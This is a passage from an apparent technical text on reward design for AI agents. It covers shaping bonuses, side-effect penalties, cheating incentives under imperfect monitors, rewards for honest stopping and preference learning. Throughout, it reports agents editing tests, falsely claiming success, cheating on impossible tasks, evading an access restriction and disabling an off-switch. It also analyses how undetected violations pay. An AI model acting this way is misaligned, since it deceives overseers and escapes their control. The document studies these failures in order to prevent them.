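The two additions rank both dishonest attempts above the honest failure, because a false report can satisfy them as easily as a true one. The shortest list gives the best order, but it is incomplete, since an agent could repair the parser, break another part of the program, admit it and still score 1.

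Leaving a criterion out is safer when it is easier to fake than to satisfy. It can also be safer when the criterion repeats another one. Knox and colleagues describe a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs, and so counts damage to the car twice. The designer may then misjudge how much the damage weighs against other factors. Leaving a criterion out can also be safer when the agent can't meet it honestly, as with the extra condition that some agents in the Hugging Face incident believed they had to satisfy.

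Even so, a short list isn't safe in general. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, the conference version of Skalse and colleagues' paper on hackability, shows that natural ways of simplifying a reward often fail to rule out hacking. Leaving out a factor is safer if it is small compared with what remains, as in the paper's cleaning-robot example, or if the agent can't make it much worse.

Confining an agent to a domain can meet the second condition. If the parser agent has no permission to edit the tests, its reward doesn't need a term for leaving them alone, and the designer has one fewer weight to choose. The reward still has to cover what the restriction doesn't prevent. A legal agent without internet access can't break into another company's systems, but it can still invent a court case, so its reward has to account for whether the cases it cites exist.

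## Rewarding progress, limiting side effects and allowing the agent to stop

An outcome reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, so an agent that fails doesn't learn how close it came. The reward also doesn't account for any damage the agent did on the way, and an agent that honestly stops gets the same zero as one that fails. Designers can add a reward term for each problem, but an agent can exploit the added terms too.

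### Paying for progress

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving toward the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting a reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known faults of this kind to the form of the bonus, and proved that another form avoids them. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how good it is to be there. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

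$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding up the bonuses over an attempt of $T$ steps, with the usual discount on later ones, gives

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the attempt began. Every policy receives the same total bonus, so the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

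Suppose the bicycle starts 2 metres from the goal and moves 1 metre per step. Without discounting, moving from 2 metres to 1 adds 1 to the bonus and moving back subtracts 1, so the loop earns nothing. The table gives the total bonus with a discount factor of 0.99, excluding the reward for reaching the goal.

| Distances along the route | Bonus of 1 for each step closer, no penalty | Potential-based bonus |
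|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 2.95 | 2.00 |
| 2, 1, 2, 1, and so on for ever | 50.25 | 2.00 |

With the first kind of bonus, the agent would circle forever unless the reward for reaching the goal exceeded about 49. With the potential-based bonus, circling adds no net bonus and delays the reward for reaching the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can still generate some bonus, contrary to a common overstatement. In the second row, the loop adds about 0.04 because of discounting, but the rest of the trip then starts two steps later and is worth 0.04 less.

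*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the best policy stays the same even if the potential is wrong or changes during training, provided that the potential is zero in every final state of a finite attempt. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for moving between states, apart from rescaling the original reward, may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

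The condition on final states is easy to break by accident. Suppose the potential is the share of a programming job that the agent has finished, and the agent keeps this value when it stops. With the job 90% done, it can stop, or it can try a last step that has a 40% chance of completing the job and a 60% chance of ruining everything. Without discounting, stopping yields 0.9 and trying yields an expected 0.8, because success brings an outcome reward of 1 and a potential of 1. The agent therefore stops. Under the outcome reward alone it would have tried, since trying yields an expected 0.4 and stopping yields 0. A designer who values unfinished work may want this result, but the bonus has still changed the goal.

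The guarantee also covers only which policy is best, and an agent may never find that policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives the example of a grid with a goal and lava, where the potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by about 8.5. Halfway to the goal, the best possible step forward earns a bonus of 0.12. A step into the lava earns 0.5, because it ends the attempt and the potential jumps from −0.5 to zero. Over the whole attempt, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total bonus, so only the task reward differs. But an agent early in training, which hasn't yet learned what later steps are worth, could come to prefer the lava.

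*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by Wiewiora, shows that for several algorithms that learn an estimated value for each action, a learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its estimates. The bonus therefore acts as a first guess about which states are good. This guess can speed up learning, but the learner has to correct it where it is wrong.

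The bonus has no effect in the simplest form of GRPO. All attempts in a group begin in the same state, so the bonus adds the same constant to each score, and subtracting the group's average removes that constant. The bonus can help a language-model agent only if training assigns credit to individual steps.

### Process rewards that prescribe a route

Most process rewards for language-model agents don't have the potential-based form. The agent earns points for a useful step and keeps them whatever happens next. In the parser task, a designer might reward the agent for reproducing the failure before editing anything, for naming the faulty function, and for running all the tests at the end. If each step earns 0.4 and a working repair earns 1, an attempt that takes all three steps but repairs nothing scores 1.2, more than the 1 scored by an agent that sees the bug while reading the code and fixes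 it without taking those steps.

Smaller rewards would correct that ranking, but they would still favour one way of working over others that are just as good. An agent can also run all the tests to earn the reward and then ignore the results.

Scoring only the outcome is also inadequate, because it can miss false reports along the way. *EnvOpt* (2026) compares two recorded attempts at a task to deliver a clip. The environment rejected a delivery in both attempts. One agent acknowledged the error, and the other claimed that it had already delivered the clip. Both later completed the approved delivery and received full reward, because the grader checked only the choice of clip, the delivery receipt and the final state. Training on that reward would give the agent no reason to prefer the truthful report.

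A grader can inspect an agent's steps without dictating them if it looks for requirements that every acceptable solution must meet. Criteria such as "the agent's reports are true" and "the agent left the tests unchanged" apply to any way of repairing a parser, while "the agent reproduced the failure first" applies to one method.

*Signed RL Environments* (2026) offers a way to check for this mistake. It releases three agent tasks, one about reporting test results honestly and two versions of a job that involves replacing a credential among other services' secrets. In each, the easy way to look finished breaks a requirement, and only the record of the attempt reveals the violation. Every task comes with two honest solutions that use different methods and 18 or 22 flawed attempts. The grader must accept both honest solutions, and some part of the reward must reduce each flawed attempt to zero.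 A grader that rejects an honest solution is probably requiring a particular method. Passing this check is only weak evidence that a grader accepts every valid approach, because two solutions can't represent them all.

### Penalising side effects without listing them

A designer can't list everything an agent might break. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose a general penalty, attainable utility preservation, for actions that greatly change what the agent could achieve later. They observe that serious damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase. So an agent that can still pursue a varied set of goals has probably also preserved what its designer cares about, even if nobody specified it.

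The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which serve only to measure this ability. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the return the agent could get under auxiliary reward $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the new reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

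The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing at that moment. The denominator puts this change on a standard scale, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and an agent that does nothing could still earn 10 on each. Pushing a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out, changes these figures to 4, 10 and 7. The total change is 9 out of 30, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the penalty for the push is 0.20. Walking round the crate might produce a total change of only 1, for a penalty of 0.02.

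Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The auxiliary rewards were random, so they contained no information about which side effects mattered. In the crate world, five such rewards were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into the corner.

A side-effect penalty that compares the present state with the one that would exist if the agent had never acted can encourage the agent to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might rescue it, collect the reward and put it back to be destroyed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive.

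The penalty also counts gains in ability, which matters when the agent could be switched off. An agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps its ability to pursue every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would let it resist correction without being penalized. But the simplest version of the method failed on this problem in a grid world where the agent had two steps in which to disable an off-switch. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever was worth 250 under an auxiliary reward for being active, and waiting one step before disabling the switch was worth 249. The penalty therefore registered a change of only 1, even though the agent would have been shut down if it had left the switch alone. Turner and colleagues suggest using a model of the environment to compare outcomes several steps ahead.

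If the penalty is too weak, the agent causes side effects, and if it is too strong, the agent does too little. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the attempt. All the auxiliary values then fell to zero, so the full penalty applied and reaching a goal worth 1 gave a net reward of only $1 - \lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.67$ that leaves 0.33, but with $\lambda$ above 1 the agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a strong penalty and weakening it until the agent becomes useful. This is safer than starting with a weak one, but it doesn't help when the task itself is a large change. An agent that has to delete an obsolete database, for example, can't do so without losing the ability to use the data.

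### Side-effect penalties for language-model agents

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that attainable utility preservation scales to complex environments. For a language-model agent, though, nobody can calculate the best return it could achieve on each auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces those returns with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple programs. The penalty $\Delta$ adds up how far each overseer's score for a proposed action differs from its score for a cautious baseline, such as deferring to a person. The system then picks the action that maximizes $U - \lambda\Delta$, where $U$ is the agent's own score.

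Suppose the parser agent scores editing the test at 1.0 and repairing the parser at 0.9, while the overseers' penalties are 0.8 and 0.2, respectively. Deferring scores 0 and has no penalty.

| λ | Edit the test | Repair the parser | Defer | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | Edit the test |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | Repair the parser |
| 5 | −3.0 | −0.1 | 0 | Defer |

Overman and Bayati adjust $\lambda$ while the agent works. After each action the system records a loss $\ell_t$, for instance 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and updates

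$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the violation rate the user will accept and $\eta$ is the step size. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\eta$ is 0.5, a violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.45 and a clean action lowers it by 0.05. Nine clean actions cancel one violation, which is why the rate settles at no more than one in ten.

They tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, where weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. They also tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that records ethical violations, and found far fewer violations with little loss of reward. In both tests, violation rates came close to the targets.

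This is good evidence that a side-effect penalty can work outside grid worlds, but the method filters the actions of a finished agent rather than training the agent to behave differently. It also relies on someone noticing each violation. An unnoticed violation lowers $\lambda$ just as a clean action would, so the system becomes less cautious when it should become more cautious. Finally, the penalty counts differences in either direction, so it penalizes an action that the overseers rate far above the baseline as much as one they rate equally far below it.

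### What a cheat is worth to the agent

A penalty for known misconduct is simpler, since the designer only has to detect the misconduct and subtract something. Suppose a cheat earns 1 if the grader misses it and costs $L$ if the grader catches it, which happens with probability $d$. Its expected value is

$$(1 - d) - dL$$

If being caught only forfeits the reward, $L$ is zero and the value is $1 - d$, which is never negative. An agent that faces an impossible task and gets nothing for stopping then has no reason not to cheat. Gans and Holden (2026) prove this in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* for cases where the attempt itself does not reduce the agent's payoff.

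With $d = 0.3$ and $L = 1$, the cheat has an expected value of $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Raising the penalty $L$ to 2 lowers this to 0.1, and it becomes negative once $L$ passes 2.33. To deter cheating, $L$ must exceed 9 if the grader catches only one cheat in ten, and 99 if it catches one in a hundred.

Large penalties also punish honest work when the grader wrongly flags it. If $L$ is 9 and the grader wrongly flags 5% of honest repairs, a repair that always works earns an average reward of $0.95 - 0.45 = 0.5$. The agent may then avoid tasks it could do well, just as a driving agent with a large crash penalty may learn never to move.

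In December 2026, Baum reached a similar conclusion in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* by analysing the incentives in agent training. When an agent earns reward for completing a mission and loses some only if an imperfect monitor detects a violation, breaking a safety rule can bring more expected reward than following it. Training can then lead the agent to treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what people want. Baum argues that better monitoring helps but doesn't remove the incentive, and that developers need a method in which more training makes an agent safer. Baum doesn't measure how strongly real agents respond to this incentive.

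The expected value can also overstate the effect of a larger penalty, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread. Suppose eight agents attempt a task in which acting without checking occasionally causes harm. Five act at once and earn 1. Two check first, which lowers their reward to 0.9. One acts at once and causes a violation. The table shows the advantage of each attempt.

| Attempt | Violation scores −1 | Violation scores −8 |
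|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, no harm | +0.42 | +0.39 |
| Checks first | +0.27 | +0.35 |
| Acts at once, causes a violation | −2.64 | −2.65 |

Making the penalty eight times larger hardly changes how strongly training discourages the violation, and checking still ranks below acting at once. In groups where nothing goes wrong, the penalty has no effect and training continues to favour skipping the check. When *TAP* (2026) multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8, most attempts in risky situations still ended in a violation, and the agent rarely checked before acting. Even where the larger penalty reduced violations, the agent didn't check more often. The paper concludes that training should stop ranking policies by their average reward, which gives too little weight to rare harm.

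### Paying the agent to stop

Rewarding the agent for stopping also makes cheating less attractive. An honest stop, like trajectory D in the parser task, then no longer scores the same as a failed cheat. If the cheat has an expected reward of 0.4, the reward for stopping must be higher than 0.4 to beat it. But the agent would then also abandon every honest attempt with less than a 40% chance of success, such as one with a 30% chance, whose expected reward is only 0.3. With $L = 2$, the cheat's expected reward is 0.1, and a stopping reward just above that makes the agent abandon only the honest attempts that were very likely to fail.

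This comparison assumes that the agent chooses once between trying and stopping. If it can try, see that its repair doesn't work and then stop for a reward of 0.41, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.41 = 0.59$, so trying first is better than stopping at once. Discounting can make stopping at once better again, because a factor of 0.99 over forty steps reduces 0.59 to 0.39. A designer who rewards stopping should therefore be careful with any term that favours short attempts. Trying first also has less benefit if the agent can't tell whether its repair worked.

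Agents may also learn to call solvable tasks impossible. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models a developer who checks a share of the reports that a task is impossible and gives no reward for those found to be false. The share is hard to choose. Suppose cheating is worth 0.4, stopping gives a reward of 0.5, and honest work on a solvable task always succeeds without a penalty. The agent doesn't know whether its task is solvable, but it correctly estimates the chance that it is. Its most rewarding choice then depends on that chance and on the share of reports the developer checks.

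| Share of reports checked | Agent stops if the chance is | Agent cheats if the chance is | Agent works honestly if the chance is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 50% | never | above 50% |
| Half | below 40% | never | above 40% |
| All | below 20% | between 20% and 40% | above 40% |

Checking half of the reports saves some honest attempts without making cheating worthwhile. Checking all of them makes stopping too risky for an unsure agent, and cheating becomes the best choice in the middle range. Only lowering the value of cheating can get the agent to work honestly on tasks below 40%, because cheating on those tasks is worth more than an honest attempt no matter how many reports are checked.

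The right share depends on how often the monitor misses cheating, and Hochberg points out that a developer can't work out that rate from the cases the monitor catches. He recommends first repairing the test or environment that rewarded the cheat, so that cheating earns no reward even when undetected.

Timing also mattered in Hochberg's simulations of a single network that learned many tasks. When the stopping reward and the penalty were both added after the network had learned to cheat, honest reports failed to replace cheating by the end of training in about half of the runs with a basic training method and in every run with Adam, a widely used optimiser. This probably happened because reports on solvable tasks were false and earned less reward than honest work, so the network learned to report less on all tasks. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this failure in nearly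 all runs. Nobody has yet tested these results on language models, but they suggest adding the stopping reward early, before a model learns to cheat.

### Graders that reward safe stopping

Impossible tasks get into training by accident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training run in May 2026 in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents stored online but had no internet access to open them. The agent kept looking for a solution for a long time and eventually tried to get around the restriction. The designers didn't know the task was impossible, so they couldn't have marked it in advance as one where stopping deserved a reward.

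Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been expanding graders that reward a model for stopping safely, asking what the user meant, or correctly reporting that a task is broken. Rewarding every report of a broken task would encourage false ones.

In GRPO, the other attempts in a group can help check an agent's claim that a task is impossible. If one of them repairs the parser honestly, that claim must be false. Failure of every attempt wouldn't prove the claim, since the task may only be hard. In trajectory D, the agent truthfully says that it found no fix and makes no claim about whether one exists. A grader could reasonably reward this more than a cheat and less than a repair.

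OpenAI has published no measurements of these graders' effects. In August 2026, it said it was already building many of its alignment advances into its next models. Its later models have low cheating rates, which is consistent with the graders working, but OpenAI also changed its monitoring, training environments and security in the same period, so the rates can't show how much the graders contributed.

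The closest evidence comes from tests in which researchers changed the instructions, not the reward. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models programming tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Two Claude models followed the specification without being told to. The other five cheated in 88% of the episodes that the researchers later repeated. The repeats added one sentence stating which requirement had priority, and no model cheated in any of the 280 episodes. In 279 of them, the agent left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict, so these models could already stop honestly.

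Permission to stop can also conflict with how success is scored. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a series of 17 experiments with six leading models, used tasks from ImpossibleBench in which every correct solution fails one visible test. Agents were told not to cheat, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task as specified. But the experimenters labelled a submission as accepted only if it passed the visible tests, which an honest agent could not do. If training used the same scoring, it would reward agents for continuing when they had been instructed to stop.

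## What a preference pair teaches

A labeller can mark trajectory D, where the agent stops honestly, as better than trajectory B, where it edits the test, without deciding how many points honesty is worth. But the label doesn't include the reason for the choice, so training has to infer it from the differences between the two attempts, and there are usually several.

### How one pair changes the reward

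Suppose the reward is linear in features, which are measurable properties of an attempt. If feature $j$ has the value $\phi_j(x)$ in attempt $x$ and the weight $w_j$, then

$$r(x) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x)$$

Let $x^+$ be the chosen attempt, $x^-$ the rejected one, and $p$ the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula currently gives to the recorded choice. The loss is $-\log p$, which is small when the model already expects the choice. Its gradient is

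$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = -(1-p)\,\big(\phi_j(x^+) - \phi_j(x^-)\big)$$

Training moves each weight opposite to its gradient, so a weight rises if the chosen attempt has more of its feature than the rejected one. If both attempts have the same amount, the weight doesn't change. If the difference between the two attempts is always the same for two features, their weights change by the same amount.

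In this example pair, trajectory A, the repair, is chosen over D. A changes ten lines of code, and the model measures length in tens of lines. All weights start at zero and the step size is 1.

| Feature | A | D | Weight after one update | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Length of code change | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Tests untouched | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
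| Report true | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If every other pair has the same differences, training on more pairs raises the first two weights together and never separates them. In a new pair, one attempt fixes the parser by changing two lines, and the other rewrites forty lines and fixes nothing. With the weights after two updates, the short repair scores 0.92 and the failed rewrite scores 3.08, so the learned reward gives a 90% chance that a person would prefer the failed rewrite.

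Honesty gets no credit either, because both attempts in the training pair were honest. If trajectory B edits one line of the test, it scores 0.08 and D scores 0, so B's false report ranks slightly above D's honest stop.

The units matter too. If the model had measured length in single lines, the first update would have set the weight on length to 5 per line. Length would then contribute 50 to A's score and the repair only 0.5.

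The factor $1-p$ shrinks as the model grows more confident. Once $p$ reaches 0.95, each update is a tenth the size of the first. A shortcut that predicts the labels well can therefore slow learning about the features that matter. A pair in which the two-line repair beats the forty-line failure would expose the shortcut, because the reward could rank it correctly only if the weight on fixing the bug were more than 3.8 times the weight on length.

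### Accurate reward models that trained bad agents

Real reward models are usually neural networks, which can combine features in more complicated ways but have the same difficulty. Researchers use the term "causal confusion" for a model's reliance on something that merely accompanies the cause of success. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and an agent can confuse running to the right with getting the coin.

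In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made an early systematic study of the problem. In their three main tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. They generated attempts by making a skilled agent act at random some of the time, and labelled pairs of attempts using a known true reward. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train an agent.

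The table compares the smallest dataset (780 pairs) with the largest (52,326 pairs). Accuracy is the share of unseen pairs that the reward model ranked correctly.

| Task | Accuracy, 780 pairs | Accuracy, 52,326 pairs | Agent's success, 780 pairs | Agent's success, 52,326 pairs | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 93.9% | 96.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
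| Feeding | 89.1% | 97.6% | 5.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 86.9% | 92.8% | 0% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

More data helped considerably in feeding but hardly at all in the other two tasks. In reaching, the agent's average true reward was lower with the largest dataset than with the smallest. The extra pairs came from the same kinds of attempt, so they could reinforce a misleading pattern as easily as correct it. More data also helped in a fourth task, a running simulation where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed. With the largest dataset, the reward model correctly scored the skilled agent above the one trained on the learned reward.

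In a reaching task, the agent learned to fold its arm and spin. The reward model's input included distractor features, such as joint angles and angular velocities, that were irrelevant to the true reward. Fast movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the training data, so the model gave it a small positive weight. The agent then spun much faster than anything in that data and received a high learned reward. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, performance improved drastically. The more distractors they left in, the worse the agent performed.

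Removing irrelevant features didn't solve the feeding task, because the model used a relevant one incorrectly. Nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so moving the spoon behind the person's head scored better than feeding them.

A missing feature also misled the reward model. In one comparison, the agent succeeded in 97% of attempts when the reward model could observe what happened to the food, but in only 4% when it couldn't. Without that information, the reward model gave more weight to the spoon's position and to irrelevant joint movements, and the agent brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. An agent with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward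 from the labels but not to do the task.

These were small networks in simulators, so the success rates are weak evidence about current language-model agents. The gap between accuracy and success is more general. The unseen pairs resembled the training pairs, but the agent searched for whatever scored highest and ended up with behaviour unlike that in either set. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because developers measure how well the model classifies preferences when they want to know how good an agent it will produce.

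### Learning from the gap between two generators

A preference pair shows a model which way to change, but not how far. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) demonstrates this with a language model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over those with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

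A consistent gap in quality between two responses may be enough to improve a model, even one that already writes better responses than either. Geng and colleagues tested this hypothesis on general ability, using an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. For each prompt, they paired a response from a 3-billion-parameter model with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. Training on the standard dataset, built from stronger models' responses with GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. In a sample of the pairs from the two smaller models, GPT-4o preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time.

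A wider quality gap between the two responses in a pair generally helped, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. But pairing responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with responses from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the trained model worse, possibly because DPO lowered the probability of both responses when both were much better than the trained model's own.

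A theorem about a simpler setting shows what the method depends on. A student and two teachers each sort inputs into two classes using a linear rule. Training moves the student towards the stronger teacher's labels and away from the weaker teacher's. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the rules of the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher match the correct rule, with 1 for a perfect match. If the inputs have enough dimensions and training runs for a suitable time, the student very probably improves when

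$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s$$

Here $s$ measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's own errors. For instance, teachers that are about 67% and 60% accurate can improve a student that is about 80% accurate if $s$ is below 0.09. Unrelated errors nearly cancel in high dimensions, so $s$ is usually close to zero. The method can fail if the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's mistakes.

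### Features of the generators

Two models differ in more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, showed how the models' habits can give away the label. Suppose the chosen response always comes from one model, which uses some feature at rate $p_c$, and the rejected response comes from another, which uses it at rate $p_r$. Someone who sees only that feature can then pick out the chosen response with accuracy

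$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of responses and the smaller in 30%, a model trained on the pairs can identify the chosen response 75% of the time from bullet points alone. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. A shortcut can also remain when bullet points are equally common overall, because the larger model may use more of them in mathematics and fewer in coding. The trained model can still exploit these differences if it recognises the subject.

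Curci and colleagues tested this on six models of up to 8 billion parameters, using an existing set of prompts. The original data came from a pool of models, and a language-model judge ranked the responses. Training on this data improved all six models on average. Training on responses from just one larger and one smaller model made three of the six worse and gave the others little or no improvement compared with the original data. Four other pairs of models produced similarly weak results. For the model the prompts were meant for, the original data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average.

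The single pairs nevertheless looked better during training. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the trained model's implied reward is higher for the chosen response, was about 27% higher for single pairs. The researchers attribute this to features of the generators. Length was one such feature for some generator pairs. For one Qwen pair, the chosen response was longer in 82% of cases, compared with 55% in the original data. Length couldn't explain the poor results for pairs of OLMo 2 models, where the chosen response was longer less than half the time. But on mathematics problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting could distinguish chosen from rejected responses. Its score for ranking the two correctly was 83% for one OLMo 2 pair and 100% for another generator pair, where chance would give 50%.

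This evidence is indirect. The original data used more generators than the single pairs, but unlike them it also used a judge, whose inconsistent labels could also lower reward accuracy. Curci and colleagues therefore tried responses from nine models without a judge, ranking the generators by benchmark scores. Average gains rose for three of the four models they trained (from 0.8 to 2.0 points for a small Gemma model) but stayed well below the gains from the original data. So the variety of generators matters, but it doesn't explain the whole difference.

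The results conflict with the success that Geng and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different prompts, generators and trained models, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible. Even a correct label may not teach what its designer expects. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) started with a model that scored about 71.1% on mathematics and trained it on four kinds of pair. In one kind, the preferred answer was correct and the rejected answer was incorrect. The second kind reversed this, and in the other two both answers were correct or both were incorrect. Each kind raised the score, to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correctness contributed to the gain, but most of it must have come from something else.

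For agents, marking every attempt by the stronger model as chosen could also reward misconduct. More capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench. Given a faulty test, a strong agent might edit it while a weak agent honestly gives up. The rule would then label the strong agent's trajectory (B) as better than the weak agent's (D).

### What people compare when they choose

Human labels avoid that rule, but learning from them requires an assumption about what people compare. Labellers often see only segments, meaning short stretches of an attempt. Most methods assume that people compare partial return, the sum of rewards within each segment $\sigma$:

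$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big)$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that judging segments by partial return ignores where they begin and end. In their example, one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The first has the higher partial return because only the second has touched the wall, but most people would say the second was driven better.

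Their alternative is regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return an agent could still get from state $s$. If nothing depends on chance, then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

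Suppose the parser agent loses 1 point per command, earns 10 for a working repair, and earns 0.5 for clearing an unrelated warning. The quickest repair takes five commands, so the best possible return from the start is 5. A labeller compares two segments of three commands each:

| Segment | Reward in the segment | Best return afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the fault, two commands from a repair | −3 | 8 | 0 |
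| Clears three warnings, no closer to a repair | −1.5 | 5 | 1.5 |

The partial-return model gives an 82% chance that the labeller prefers clearing warnings to finding the fault, while the regret model gives an 82% chance of the opposite preference.

The two models agree if the labeller compares complete attempts that begin in the same state and involve no chance, because no reward remains after either one ends. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete attempts partly for this reason, but acknowledges that this makes it harder to work out which steps deserved the credit.

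When chance is involved, the full definition of regret compares each action's expected return with the best expected return available, so it measures the quality of a decision regardless of luck. Partial return can favour a bad decision that turned out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. It can likewise favour an agent's decision to delete a file without checking whether anyone needs it, if nobody does.

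Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching 50 people the rewards in a simulated delivery task and collecting 1,812 preferences between segments. Regret predicted the preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. At those losses, regret typically gave the recorded choice a probability of about 57%, and partial return about 54%. Neither model predicted individual choices well, partly because some people answered that they had no preference.

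The regret model also assumes that people recognise good decisions, which is harder in a long software task than on a small map. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two that accounts for future consequences but assumes the labeller knows less about the environment. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, arguing that people judge an unfinished attempt by how they expect it to continue.

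### When training assumes the wrong comparison

Suppose people judge by regret, but the training method assumes they judge by partial return. From enough comparisons in the parser example, the method could learn a value of 0 for each command that leads towards the repair and −0.5 for clearing a warning, while the true rewards are −1 and −0.5. It would have learned each action's advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available, and would treat it as a reward.

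*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that using advantages as rewards is harmless if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state then has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so an agent that maximises their sum still behaves optimally. Using exact advantages is equivalent to adding a potential-based bonus to the true reward, with the best return available from each state as the potential, and it can speed up learning. This may explain why methods based on partial return work well even though partial return describes people's preferences poorly.

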